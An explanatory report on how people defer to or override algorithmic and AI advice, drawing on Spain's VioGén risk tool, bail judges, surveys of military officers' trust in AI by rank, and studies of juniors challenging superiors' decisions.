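When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer goes through a questionnaire with her and marks each risk indicator as present or absent. VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Police protection depends on the level and ranges from occasional discreet checks to guarding the woman's home.

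The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took that figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had asked the ministry for the system's data but never received it.

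Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which may have come from a newer count or repeated the old one. The 2014 rate is a poor guide to how often officers agree with the current system, because the system has changed a great deal since then. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2019 revision added a separate calculation of homicide risk, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) then introduced a new protocol.

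At one point, Eticas also changes the meaning of the figure, writing that 95% of officers left the score alone, rather than that officers left it alone in 95% of cases. Officers would leave 95% of scores alone if each of them changed one score in 20, but also if one officer in 20 changed every score and the rest changed none. The figure therefore cannot show whether senior or experienced officers override more.

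### What high agreement can mean

Officers who agree with VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases may be correcting all of its mistakes or only a few. Suppose it gives the same level as a careful officer would in 95 of 100 cases, and officers correct the other five. They have then corrected every mistake. If it gives the right level in only 75 cases and officers correct five, their agreement rate is still 95%, but they have missed 20 of the 25 mistakes.

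AlgorithmWatch reports that a study led by Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, found that the system had an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who is assaulted again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who isn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1. VioGén is therefore useful but makes many mistakes. Still, an officer who knows only the answers on the form may have no better option than to accept its score.

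The deaths of women with low scores are also hard to interpret. According to The Star, a judicial review covered 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed, and 55 of the women were rated negligible or low risk. Those two levels made up about 87% of active cases in 2021, according to the Eticas audit. If that share applied throughout, women at the higher levels were roughly five times as likely to be killed, so the score was informative. The comparison is rough because the share varied over the years and because women with higher scores received more protection. It also doesn't show how many of the 55 deaths an officer could have foreseen.

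The rules for changing a score also affect recorded agreement. Eticas reports that officers can raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high has to accept it, and the record counts this as agreement. In at least one case, however, officers lowered a rating. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 court ruling against the Interior Ministry over the inadequate protection of a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and officers reduced it to "unappreciated" without further inquiries. The court criticized these officers, who had overridden the system rather than deferred to it. The rule against lowering scores may have come later, or the officers may have got around it.

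Officers can also influence the score before the system calculates it. They decide whether each indicator is present, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present and then accept the higher score. The record would show that the officer agreed with the system, although the officer's judgment had determined the result. Comparing interview recordings with the completed forms would show how often this happens.

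Changing a score may also take up an officer's time or cause trouble with a superior. Eticas cites a 2020 study that found officers relied more on the automated score when the pandemic increased their workload. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job advisers had similar difficulties with a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories. According to EDPS, the advisers had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override the system, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser in such an office might have accepted a category they thought was wrong.

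López-Ossorio told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience using VioGén tend to trust its results. If so, familiarity may make police more likely to agree with the system. But he has been in charge of it since its early stages, and his remark doesn't show whether experienced officers accept more wrong scores or have learned that the scores are usually right.

### Support staff and the inverted U

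In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (2022), Ryan Allen and Prithwiraj Choudhury studied whether experience helps people use a system well. They compared how the same corporate IT support workers performed when they resolved some technical problems manually and others with an algorithmic tool.

Allen and Choudhury expected experience to make workers better at spotting wrong advice but less willing to accept right advice. That ability grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so this reluctance could eventually outweigh it. The benefit from the tool would then rise with experience and later fall, in an inverted U.

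Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool than without it. Interviews and further analysis suggested that the most experienced workers were best able to judge the advice but rejected it because they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences. In laboratory studies, by contrast, people often discount advice because they are overconfident.

The support curve resembles the one from the nine-country aircraft experiment, but it shows how much the tool improved people's work depending on their experience in the task, while the aircraft curve shows how often people changed their answers depending on their background in AI. Someone could therefore be at the top of one curve and the bottom of the other.

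The inverted U may also depend on how accurate the tool is. In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, a newcomer working alone is right 60% of the time, a worker with moderate experience 70% and a veteran 80%. When the tool gives advice, the newcomer follows all of it, the worker with moderate experience accepts 90% of correct advice and rejects 70% of wrong advice, and the veteran ignores it.

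| | Accuracy alone | With a tool that is right 60% of the time | With a tool that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer** | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| **Moderate experience** | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| **Veteran** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With the weaker tool, only the moderately experienced worker benefits, which produces the inverted U. With the better tool, the newcomer gains 30 points, the moderately experienced worker 18 and the veteran none, so the benefit falls with experience. The newcomer can't judge the advice, but this does little harm when the advice is nearly always right. This may be why the novices in the tutoring experiment gained more from AI than the trained tutors did, and it suggests that the support workers' results may not apply to a much better tool.

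Experience was not randomly assigned. Workers who stay in technical support for many years may differ in other ways from those who leave or get promoted. Comparing each worker's results with and without the tool controls for general ability, but not for attitudes to new software.

### Why override records mislead

Most organisations have only records of ordinary work, in which nobody handled the same kind of case both with and without the system. Staff are also more likely to override the system when a case is unusual, and often they should. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that contextual information the AI lacked improved radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. A support worker may likewise know that a customer's office is moving that week, or a police officer may have seen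 how frightened a woman was.

Junior and senior staff can override a system at different rates simply because they handle different cases. Suppose a department gives its veterans 40 unusual cases in every 100 and its newcomers 10. Both groups override the system in half of the unusual cases and in none of the ordinary ones. The veterans' override rate will be 20% and the newcomers' 5%. The veterans will appear more averse to algorithms, although both groups respond to the same case in the same way.

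Comparing the outcomes of cases in which staff followed a system with those in which they overrode it can make good overrides look bad. Suppose 80 of a department's 100 cases are ordinary, and staff follow the system in all of them, with a 95% success rate. The other 20 are unusual and go well 50% of the time if staff follow the system and 70% if they override it. If staff override the system in half of the unusual cases, 81 of the 90 cases in which they followed it will go well (90%), compared with 7 of the 10 in which they overrode it (70%). Overriding will appear to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, although it raised the chance of success by 20 points in each case where staff did it.

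Another problem is that records often show the outcome only for the option staff chose. Consider 100 defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing before trial. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 fail to return to court or commit another offence, and detains the other 20. If 8 of those 20 would also have failed to return or reoffended, the judge detained a group four times as risky as those released. If only 2 would have, the judge did no better than choosing at random. The court's records are identical in both cases because nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done.

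When an override changes how staff treat someone, even a complete record of outcomes can mislead. MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* cites research finding that staff mostly use overrides to raise offenders' risk scores, and that overrides make the scores less accurate at predicting reoffending. But a higher score can lead to closer supervision. If supervision prevents an offence, a justified override will look like a false alarm. If it uncovers an offence that would otherwise have gone undetected, the override will look more accurate than it was.

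### Judges whose overrides can be compared

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2023 working paper *Algorithmic recommendations and human discretion* studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and it addressed the problem of missing outcomes. Courts had assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. A strict judge detains some people whom a lenient judge would release, so the lenient judge's cases give some indication of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

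The researchers used this variation to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge. Matching the share matters because a judge who detains almost everyone will see little misconduct even with no skill at judging risk.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

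Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could instead give more discretion to judges whose overrides have worked, but it would need many cases from each judge to distinguish skill from luck.

The method still depends on assumptions. Even the most lenient judge detains some defendants, so the researchers must extrapolate to people no judge released. Judges may also be trying to prevent especially serious offences. If so, an override that looks mistaken on a simple count of misconduct might be reasonable. The comparison also cannot establish why some judges do better.

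### Other ways to test overrides

Random assignment of cases also makes comparisons between junior and senior staff fairer. If both groups get the same mix of cases, a difference in their override rates can't come from the department giving senior staff harder cases. The difference could still come from age, training or prior experience with AI rather than seniority.

An organisation can instead randomise who sees the advice. The decisions of people who don't see it provide a baseline that agreement rates lack. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made decisions about recruitment and lending. Some saw an AI's recommendations and others did not, and one of the two AI systems was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

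Organisations can use planted cases to test employees' judgement when the right answers to real cases are unknown. Some X-ray screening systems occasionally insert a fictional threat into the images and then tell the screener whether they caught it. An organisation could adapt this to decision support by planting similar cases with known answers, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones. It could then calculate how often each employee accepts right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The planted cases must look like real ones, and nobody outside the test should be harmed if an employee gets one wrong.

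Police could study officers' judgments about VioGén's scores without withholding protection from women at random, which would be unethical. For a random sample of cases, a second officer could watch a recording of the interview and choose a risk level without seeing the score. The share of cases in which this officer disagreed with VioGén would show how often the first officer might have had reason to override it. If second officers disagreed in about 5% of cases, the first officers' high rate of agreement with VioGén would need no special explanation. If they disagreed in 30%, either the first officers were deferring to the score or something was discouraging them from changing it. Police could give each woman the higher of the two levels of protection, so that no one received less because of the study.

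## How far trust in AI differs by military rank

The evidence on military rank comes mostly from surveys of how much officers say they trust AI, not from records of how they use its advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the US military's future generals and admirals study. Nearly 100 officers took part and gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

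The experiment used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate profiles whose features vary at random. Officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, then rated their trust in nine profiles of the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each profile described nine features, including the system's precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

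Because every feature is assigned at random, the most and least precise systems have, on average, the same mix of other features. Any difference between their average trust ratings, beyond sampling error, is due to precision. Systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, so the extra precision raised trust by 0.11. The same method gives the effects of the other features.

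| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Change on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum precision** | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| **Full autonomy** | Control shared with humans | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| **Highest number of civilian deaths** | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| **International regulation** | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but the size of that effect depends on the range of deaths Lushenko chose. One officer commented on systems that caused 1,000 to 2,000 civilian deaths. If the worst case had been 20 deaths, the effect would probably have been much smaller.

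The officers' average trust was almost the same under international regulation (0.67) as under American regulation (0.66), although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. They wanted some regulation but showed little sign of caring whose it was. They also trusted systems more if these contributed a lot to the mission, or if they gathered intelligence instead of carrying out strikes. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference.

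The officers' trust in AI was conditional, but they were not hostile to it. Lushenko describes them as sceptical, but most of the averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Even the systems with the most civilian deaths averaged 0.47, or about 2.9 out of 5.

The ratings are weaker evidence about deference to advice. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the officers read profiles that included the results of using the technology, which nobody knows when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. An officer who gave a low rating to a system that killed many civilians may have disapproved of the result more than doubted the system's reliability. Lushenko also presents the findings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, although the instructions quoted in the paper don't mention strategic advice.

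### What the experiment found about rank

Lushenko reports that trust can vary across ranks, "though to a limited degree", and suggests that senior officers have absorbed a strong professional culture. The discussion of the results gives no size or margin of error for this variation. Lushenko refers readers to the supplement for checks on attentiveness and for interactions between features, but not for the claim about rank.

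The conjoint design is much less useful for comparing ranks than for comparing levels of precision. Lushenko randomly assigned the features of the technology, but the officers already held their ranks. Each officer also rated systems at several levels of precision but had only one rank, so a comparison between ranks is based on fewer than 100 people, not 800 independent ratings.

Another comparison between officers shows how imprecise such estimates can be. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for the use of AI rated their trust 0.14 higher, which exceeds the effect of maximum precision. But this difference was significant only at the 10% level, which implies a margin of error of around 0.15. If the comparison between ranks was equally imprecise, it could easily have missed a difference as large as the effect of precision.

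The sample also covers only part of the hierarchy. Lushenko deliberately recruited a large share of field-grade officers, who in the Army are majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Most participants were between 36 and 55. If trust fell by 0.04 with each promotion from lieutenant to captain, major, lieutenant colonel and colonel, lieutenants and colonels would differ by 0.16, but majors and colonels by only 0.08. Trust could therefore vary little among senior officers but much more across the whole officer corps, and the limited variation among senior officers need not come from a shared professional culture.

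### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the War College officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. The article doesn't give the size of either difference.

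Comparing cadets with senior officers is the best available way to compare levels of seniority, because the two groups took related surveys only a month apart. But cadets are also younger and have served for less time, and few can have been responsible for a strike that hit the wrong people. Any of these differences could make them more tolerant of an inaccurate system.

A common explanation is that younger personnel are "digital natives" who trust AI because they grew up with computers. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined this explanation in a 2024 article on US military cadets. Lushenko cites the article as evidence that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in strategic decisions, and do not want to hand decisions over completely to machines. This is compatible with the survey result, since cadets can trust AI more than their elders do without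 trusting it unconditionally.

In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants" as natives. He thinks training could lead them to trust "minotaur warfare", in which machines direct human soldiers, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. If so, cadets' trust depends partly on what the military teaches them, not only on their generation. Testing this would require comparing cadets who had received such training with similar cadets who had not.

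Sparrow warns against assuming that digital natives know best. People who have grown up with a technology may understand it better, or they may be so used to it that they no longer notice its faults. The cadets' greater trust could reflect either knowledge or habituation, and the survey didn't measure whether that trust was justified.

It isn't clear that younger people generally trust military AI more than older people do. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a finding that support for lethal autonomous weapons was unrelated to age. In another survey it covers, older men were the most likely to see benefits in autonomous weapons. These results concern the public's support for weapons, so they are only a rough guide to officers' trust in AI.

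### British and Finnish officers

Research on British personnel does not allow a comparison. Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) as evidence that senior British officers judge military AI by much the same factors as American officers do. But that study, in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, is about using science or technology to raise human abilities above their normal limits. Its 43 survey participants rated the importance of ethical principles such as informed consent and human dignity, so even a clear difference between ranks would reveal little about who trusts a machine's advice.

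*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, reports a survey of 134 officers who took Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. The officers were asked whether they could rely directly on an AI system's "common operational picture", a shared overview of the forces and events in an area. Many said they could if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others wanted a person to help interpret the picture, or thought that AI was not ready yet.

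These officers had all served for roughly 10 to 15 years, so the survey has no junior group to compare them with. It does show that the date of a survey matters. The researchers also asked whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, opinion had shifted markedly against such a limit, and most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible. Seniority can't explain the change, because the earlier respondents were at the same career stage. Different people took the course each time, but the spread of AI in the two years between surveys is an obvious possible cause.

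Anyone who compared senior officers surveyed in 2023 with junior officers surveyed in 2025 could mistake a change over those two years for an effect of rank. Turunen and Keinonen caution that their results are not directly comparable with American and Australian surveys, because the questions, military education and cultures differ.

### How an age difference can look like a rank difference

Like AI background, age can create a false rank effect, even if both groups answer the same questions on the same day. In this invented example, trust depends only on age. Officers under 35 give AI an average rating of 0.70, and older officers give it 0.60.

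| | 100 junior officers | 100 senior officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 35** | 90 people, average 0.70 | 10 people, average 0.70 |
| **35 or over** | 10 people, average 0.60 | 90 people, average 0.60 |
| **Whole group** | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The junior officers' average trust is 0.08 higher, almost as large a difference as full autonomy made in Lushenko's experiment. But promoting a junior officer would not change that officer's trust. Comparing only officers of similar age would show no difference between the ranks.

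It is barely possible to compare cadets and War College students of the same age, because very few cadets are over 35 and few War College students can be much younger than that.

If cadets use chatbots more than colonels do, the difference in use could widen or narrow the apparent gap in trust between ranks, depending on whether regular use makes people more trusting or more wary.

Including enlisted personnel would help to separate age from rank, because a 40-year-old sergeant ranks below a 23-year-old lieutenant. The sergeant should trust AI less if trust falls with age, and the lieutenant should trust it less if trust falls with rank. The comparison would be imperfect because sergeants and lieutenants also differ in education and duties. A stronger test would follow officers who narrowly won or missed promotion. The two groups should be similar in age, service and experience of AI, so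 a gap in trust that opened after the promotions would be much better evidence that rank matters.

### Trust, support and behaviour

Officers may also support the use of a system they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in October 2023. Some officers read about an AI technology that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

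Officers were most negative about strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than the baseline group's, and their support was 18.3% lower. They were more supportive of tactical decisions under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, though they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept this kind of warfare because the Army and Navy are building their plans around it.

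The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap between support and trust, because the gap appeared mainly in this one scenario. A rating of 3 may not mean the same thing for both questions, but that difference should have produced a similar gap in the other scenarios.

Officers can also reasonably support a system they don't trust. An officer who expects a system to identify targets correctly 80% of the time might not trust it, but might still want it if a hurried team of analysts manages only 70%. Competition with other countries is another reason, and the Finnish officers justified using AI partly because adversaries use it. In the conjoint experiment, however, officers trusted a technology about equally whichever country had also adopted it. Officers may conclude that they need a system because an adversary has one, without being any more confident that it works.

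In the 2023 experiment, more educated officers also trusted AI less. Lushenko takes this to mean that greater knowledge raises doubts about AI, but the experiment didn't assign education at random. Senior officers usually have more formal education than junior ones, so education is another trait that could make rank appear to affect trust.

An officer's trust in an AI system or support for it doesn't show how the officer would respond to a wrong recommendation. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than civilians did, yet were less than half as likely to follow its wrong advice. An officer who supports a system but distrusts it might check every output, or follow it without checking because a superior has endorsed it.

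Researchers could measure trust, support and deference together by adding cases with known answers to a survey like Lushenko's. Officers would rate their trust in a system and their support for it, then receive a mixture of right and wrong recommendations from it. If senior officers reported less trust but followed wrong recommendations as often as their juniors, their scepticism would have little effect on their decisions.

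## Challenging an output that a superior has endorsed

An officer's own trust in a machine may matter less once a superior has accepted its output. A lieutenant who doubts a system's identification of a target can normally reject it or ask for a second look. If the colonel has already accepted the identification, the lieutenant has to contradict the colonel as well. The hypothesis is that the authority gradient adds to automation bias, so juniors let through machine errors they would have caught if no superior had endorsed them.

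The evidence on challenging a machine's output after a superior has endorsed it is indirect. Some researchers have studied juniors who need to challenge a senior person, and others have studied people who disagree with a machine under social pressure. None of these experiments randomly assigned military personnel to be told that a superior had accepted a machine's output.

### What an endorsement changes

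Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a junior thinks there is a probability p that the machine's output is wrong. Challenging it costs the junior c, perhaps in embarrassment or a worse appraisal, and has a probability q of reversing the decision. Challenging is worthwhile if

p > 1/2 + c / (2q)

A junior who risks nothing by speaking up should do so whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If speaking up harms the junior a fifth as much as a wrong decision would, and always changes the decision, the junior needs to be 60% sure that the output is wrong. If it changes the decision only half the time, the junior needs to be 70% sure. A superior's endorsement could make a challenge more harmful to the junior and less likely to succeed.

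An endorsement can also be evidence that the machine is right. Suppose a junior is right 80% of the time and a machine 70% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is wrong is 63%. If a superior who is right 75% of the time has examined the evidence separately and reached the machine's answer, that chance falls to 36%.

| | Chance the machine is wrong | Doubt needed to speak up | Junior's best choice |
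|---|---|---|---|
| **No superior involved** | 63% | 50% | Challenge |
| **Superior accepted the output unchecked, and a challenge always works** | 63% | 60% | Challenge |
| **Superior accepted it unchecked, and a challenge works half the time** | 63% | 70% | Keep quiet |
| **Superior checked independently, and a challenge costs nothing** | 36% | 50% | Defer |

A junior who thinks a machine's output is wrong may still go along with it once a superior has endorsed it. Some juniors do so because they fear contradicting the superior, though they still believe the output is wrong. Others take the endorsement as evidence that the output is right and change their minds. Asking juniors for their answers in private would help distinguish these reasons, which their decisions alone do not reveal, because fear of the superior should then matter much less, while the information in the endorsement would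 matter just as much.

Superiors often see the machine's output before they form an opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the output is correct than an independent check would be. A junior who treats that agreement as independent may count one machine error as two pieces of evidence.

### First officers and captains

The best-known evidence of juniors failing to correct seniors comes from aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the accidents. First officers, who rank below captains, made 54 of the 70.

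First officers made 54 of the 70 failures, captains 10 and flight engineers six. Deference to rank may explain some of this difference, but first officers also did most of the monitoring. In more than 80% of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was supposed to watch for mistakes. If first officers were monitoring on 30 flights and captains on seven, and pilots made these failures only while monitoring, first officers averaged 1.8 failures per flight and captains 1.4. With only seven flights in the captains' group, this is very little evidence that juniors monitor seniors less well than the reverse.

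The kinds of error that went unchallenged are more suggestive.

| Type of error | Errors identified | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situational awareness** | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| **Tactical decision** | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| **Aircraft handling** | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| **Procedure** | 73 | 11 | 15% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors, most often by failing to change their course of action when the situation required it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the US aviation regulator, suggests that a first officer may worry that questioning such a decision will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Pointing out a forgotten switch is less likely to look like a challenge.

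But tactical errors are also harder to spot. Of the 28 that went unchallenged, 20 were omissions, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. An omission has no single moment when the first officer should clearly speak up, and the captain may be about to act. Situational awareness errors, such as flying to the wrong altitude, went unchallenged even more often, although they concern facts more than the captain's authority. Many first officers may not have noticed them. The investigators could not tell which errors first officers had missed and which they had noticed but not mentioned, because accident evidence rarely shows what a pilot thought but did not say.

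Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so captains fly about half of ordinary flights. But captains were flying in 13 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB thought this comparison was fairest. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It could mean that flights are more dangerous when the first officer has to correct the captain, but the NTSB drew no conclusion. In a NASA simulation, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. Captains may therefore make worse decisions when they are flying, whether or not first officers hesitate to correct them.

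Inexperience is another possible cause. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, and 11 of the 15 crews with available records were on their first day together. The accident files exclude every flight on which a first officer spoke up and prevented a crash, so they cannot show how often first officers keep quiet.

The 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, shows how little time a junior may have to object. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the captain gave a wrong order after a sudden change in the wind, and the first officer did not question it. The crash killed 37 people. It is unclear whether the first officer would have objected if there had been a few more seconds.

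### Orders in the operating theatre

Researchers can plant an error in a simulation and observe how juniors respond. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, put anaesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had explicitly refused transfusions for religious reasons. The team was formal and impersonal in some sessions and informal and friendly in others.

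Most trainees complied with the order, and most did not question it even in the friendly team. They had a clear written reason to object, the patient's stated wishes. People who doubt an AI's output often have no such reason, so they may find it even harder to challenge a supervisor.

The experiment varied how hierarchical the team felt, but the supervisor outranked the trainee in both versions, so it does not isolate the effect of rank. Some trainees may have complied because they thought saving the patient's life mattered more than the refusal. Having a fellow trainee give the same order would show how many trainees obeyed because it came from a supervisor.

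A supervisor's manner may have some effect on how trainees challenge decisions. In *Power and conflict* (2015), 34 trainees faced an airway emergency with a consultant who behaved either strictly or openly and made clearly wrong decisions, giving them four chances to object. The median of their best scores for challenging was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and groups of about 17 are too small to confirm or rule out an effect.

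Junior staff sometimes challenge their seniors. Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, found that anaesthetists with one or two years of training challenged a scripted error effectively, and that those with two years did so faster and better. Years of training were not randomly assigned, but the result fits the idea that people object more readily when they are more confident in their judgement.

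Juniors may also object in ways that are easy to miss. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes 13 runs of a simulation in which an obstetrician deliberately made errors and behaved unprofessionally. Staff with less authority mostly challenged the obstetrician indirectly. Similarly, a junior analyst might ask whether the AI has seen the latest images instead of saying that it is wrong. An organisation that recorded only formal overrides would count that analyst as agreeing.

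### Can training make juniors speak up?

Trials of training people to speak up have had mixed results. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, researchers in Boston randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated emergency. The emergency included problems caused by a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. The 35 who had already taken the workshop were not significantly more likely than the others to speak up about any of these problems.

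The trial could have missed a useful effect, because if about half of each group spoke up, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of 23 percentage points. The participants were also fully qualified, so a junior's fear of a supervisor doesn't fully explain their reluctance. The obstacles they mentioned most included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Only some of these are about rank, and a workshop on what to say does little to help someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong.

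*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that anaesthesia residents who had learned ways to challenge a supervisor's decision performed better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received general teamwork training. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. The nurses may have learned to speak up despite their discomfort, or may have recognised what the exercise was testing.

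Training may also fail if the workplace discourages people from using it. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, a review of 34 studies, concludes that hierarchy and psychological safety (whether people feel safe to speak) affect whether such efforts succeed. Assertiveness training may make a challenge less uncomfortable, but it cannot stop a superior from ignoring or punishing the challenge.

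The simulations measured whether people challenged errors, but not whether they would also challenge correct decisions, so a course that made trainees object to everything would look like a success. An equivalent course for military AI would need a test in which superiors had endorsed some right outputs and some wrong ones, so that trainees who objected to everything would be marked down.

### When the boss uses AI

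An experiment on office work comes closer to testing the hypothesis, because it varied whether a superior or colleagues favoured AI. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant with a market analysis to write. In the scenario, either their superior or their colleagues usually consulted one of two sources, an AI tool or a senior analyst. Participants then read which source they had chosen as the consultant and that the client was unhappy with the report, and rated their regret from 1 to 5.

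Regret was 0.16 points higher when the norm came from a superior, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate covers all the scenarios, including those in which the consultant did what the superior did. The scenarios in which AI was the norm are more relevant.

| Average regret when AI was the norm | Superior uses AI | Colleagues use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **New consultant also uses AI** | 4.01 | 3.82 |
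| **New consultant asks a senior analyst** | 3.42 | 3.10 |

Departing from the superior's practice produced 0.32 points more regret than departing from the colleagues' practice, but following the superior also produced 0.19 points more regret than following colleagues. The additional regret from defying a superior is therefore only 0.13 points, with a margin of error of almost 0.6. The experiment gives no sign that defying a superior over AI adds regret of its own, but it could easily have missed such an effect.

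People also felt more regret when they had copied the superior and used AI (4.01) than when they had gone against the superior and asked the analyst (3.42). If regret guides behaviour, this is the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest. However, asking a senior analyst also defers to a senior person. The superior had used AI in general but had not endorsed the particular answer that turned out to be poor. The participants also only imagined regretting a choice that the researchers had made for them, and did not have to tell a real superior that the machine was wrong.

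### Discomfort, penalties and obedience to AI

People may find it uncomfortable to disagree with a machine even when no superior is involved. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies with 1,445 online workers, using image-classification tasks so easy that people could do them perfectly without help. Substantial percentages of the workers still followed the AI's wrong recommendations. Discomfort at disagreeing with it partly accounted for this.

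Participants could see the right answer, so they had little reason to treat the AI as better informed. The result is therefore good evidence that something besides information can make people defer. It is weaker evidence that discomfort is the cause, because the researchers measured discomfort but did not randomly assign it. Some workers may have followed the AI because they assumed their employer wanted that answer, in which case they were treating the AI's output as already endorsed by their employer.

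Participants conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life. Military personnel might therefore resist a wrong output more when lives are at stake. But high stakes could also make them more afraid to contradict a commander, and the participants were online workers who had no commander.

Employers can add a financial penalty to such discomfort. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which managers set workers' bonuses after seeing the results of the workers' decisions. Workers who ignored the AI's advice received lower bonuses even when they had made better decisions. The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the reduction.

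A manager might defend such a penalty by saying that the worker was lucky and that following the AI would usually work better. That defence would be reasonable if the AI was generally more accurate than the worker, but not if the worker had information that the AI lacked. Either way, a worker who expects the penalty has a reason to accept an output they believe is probably wrong. The manager need not endorse each output, because workers can already tell from the bonus that the manager will side with the AI.

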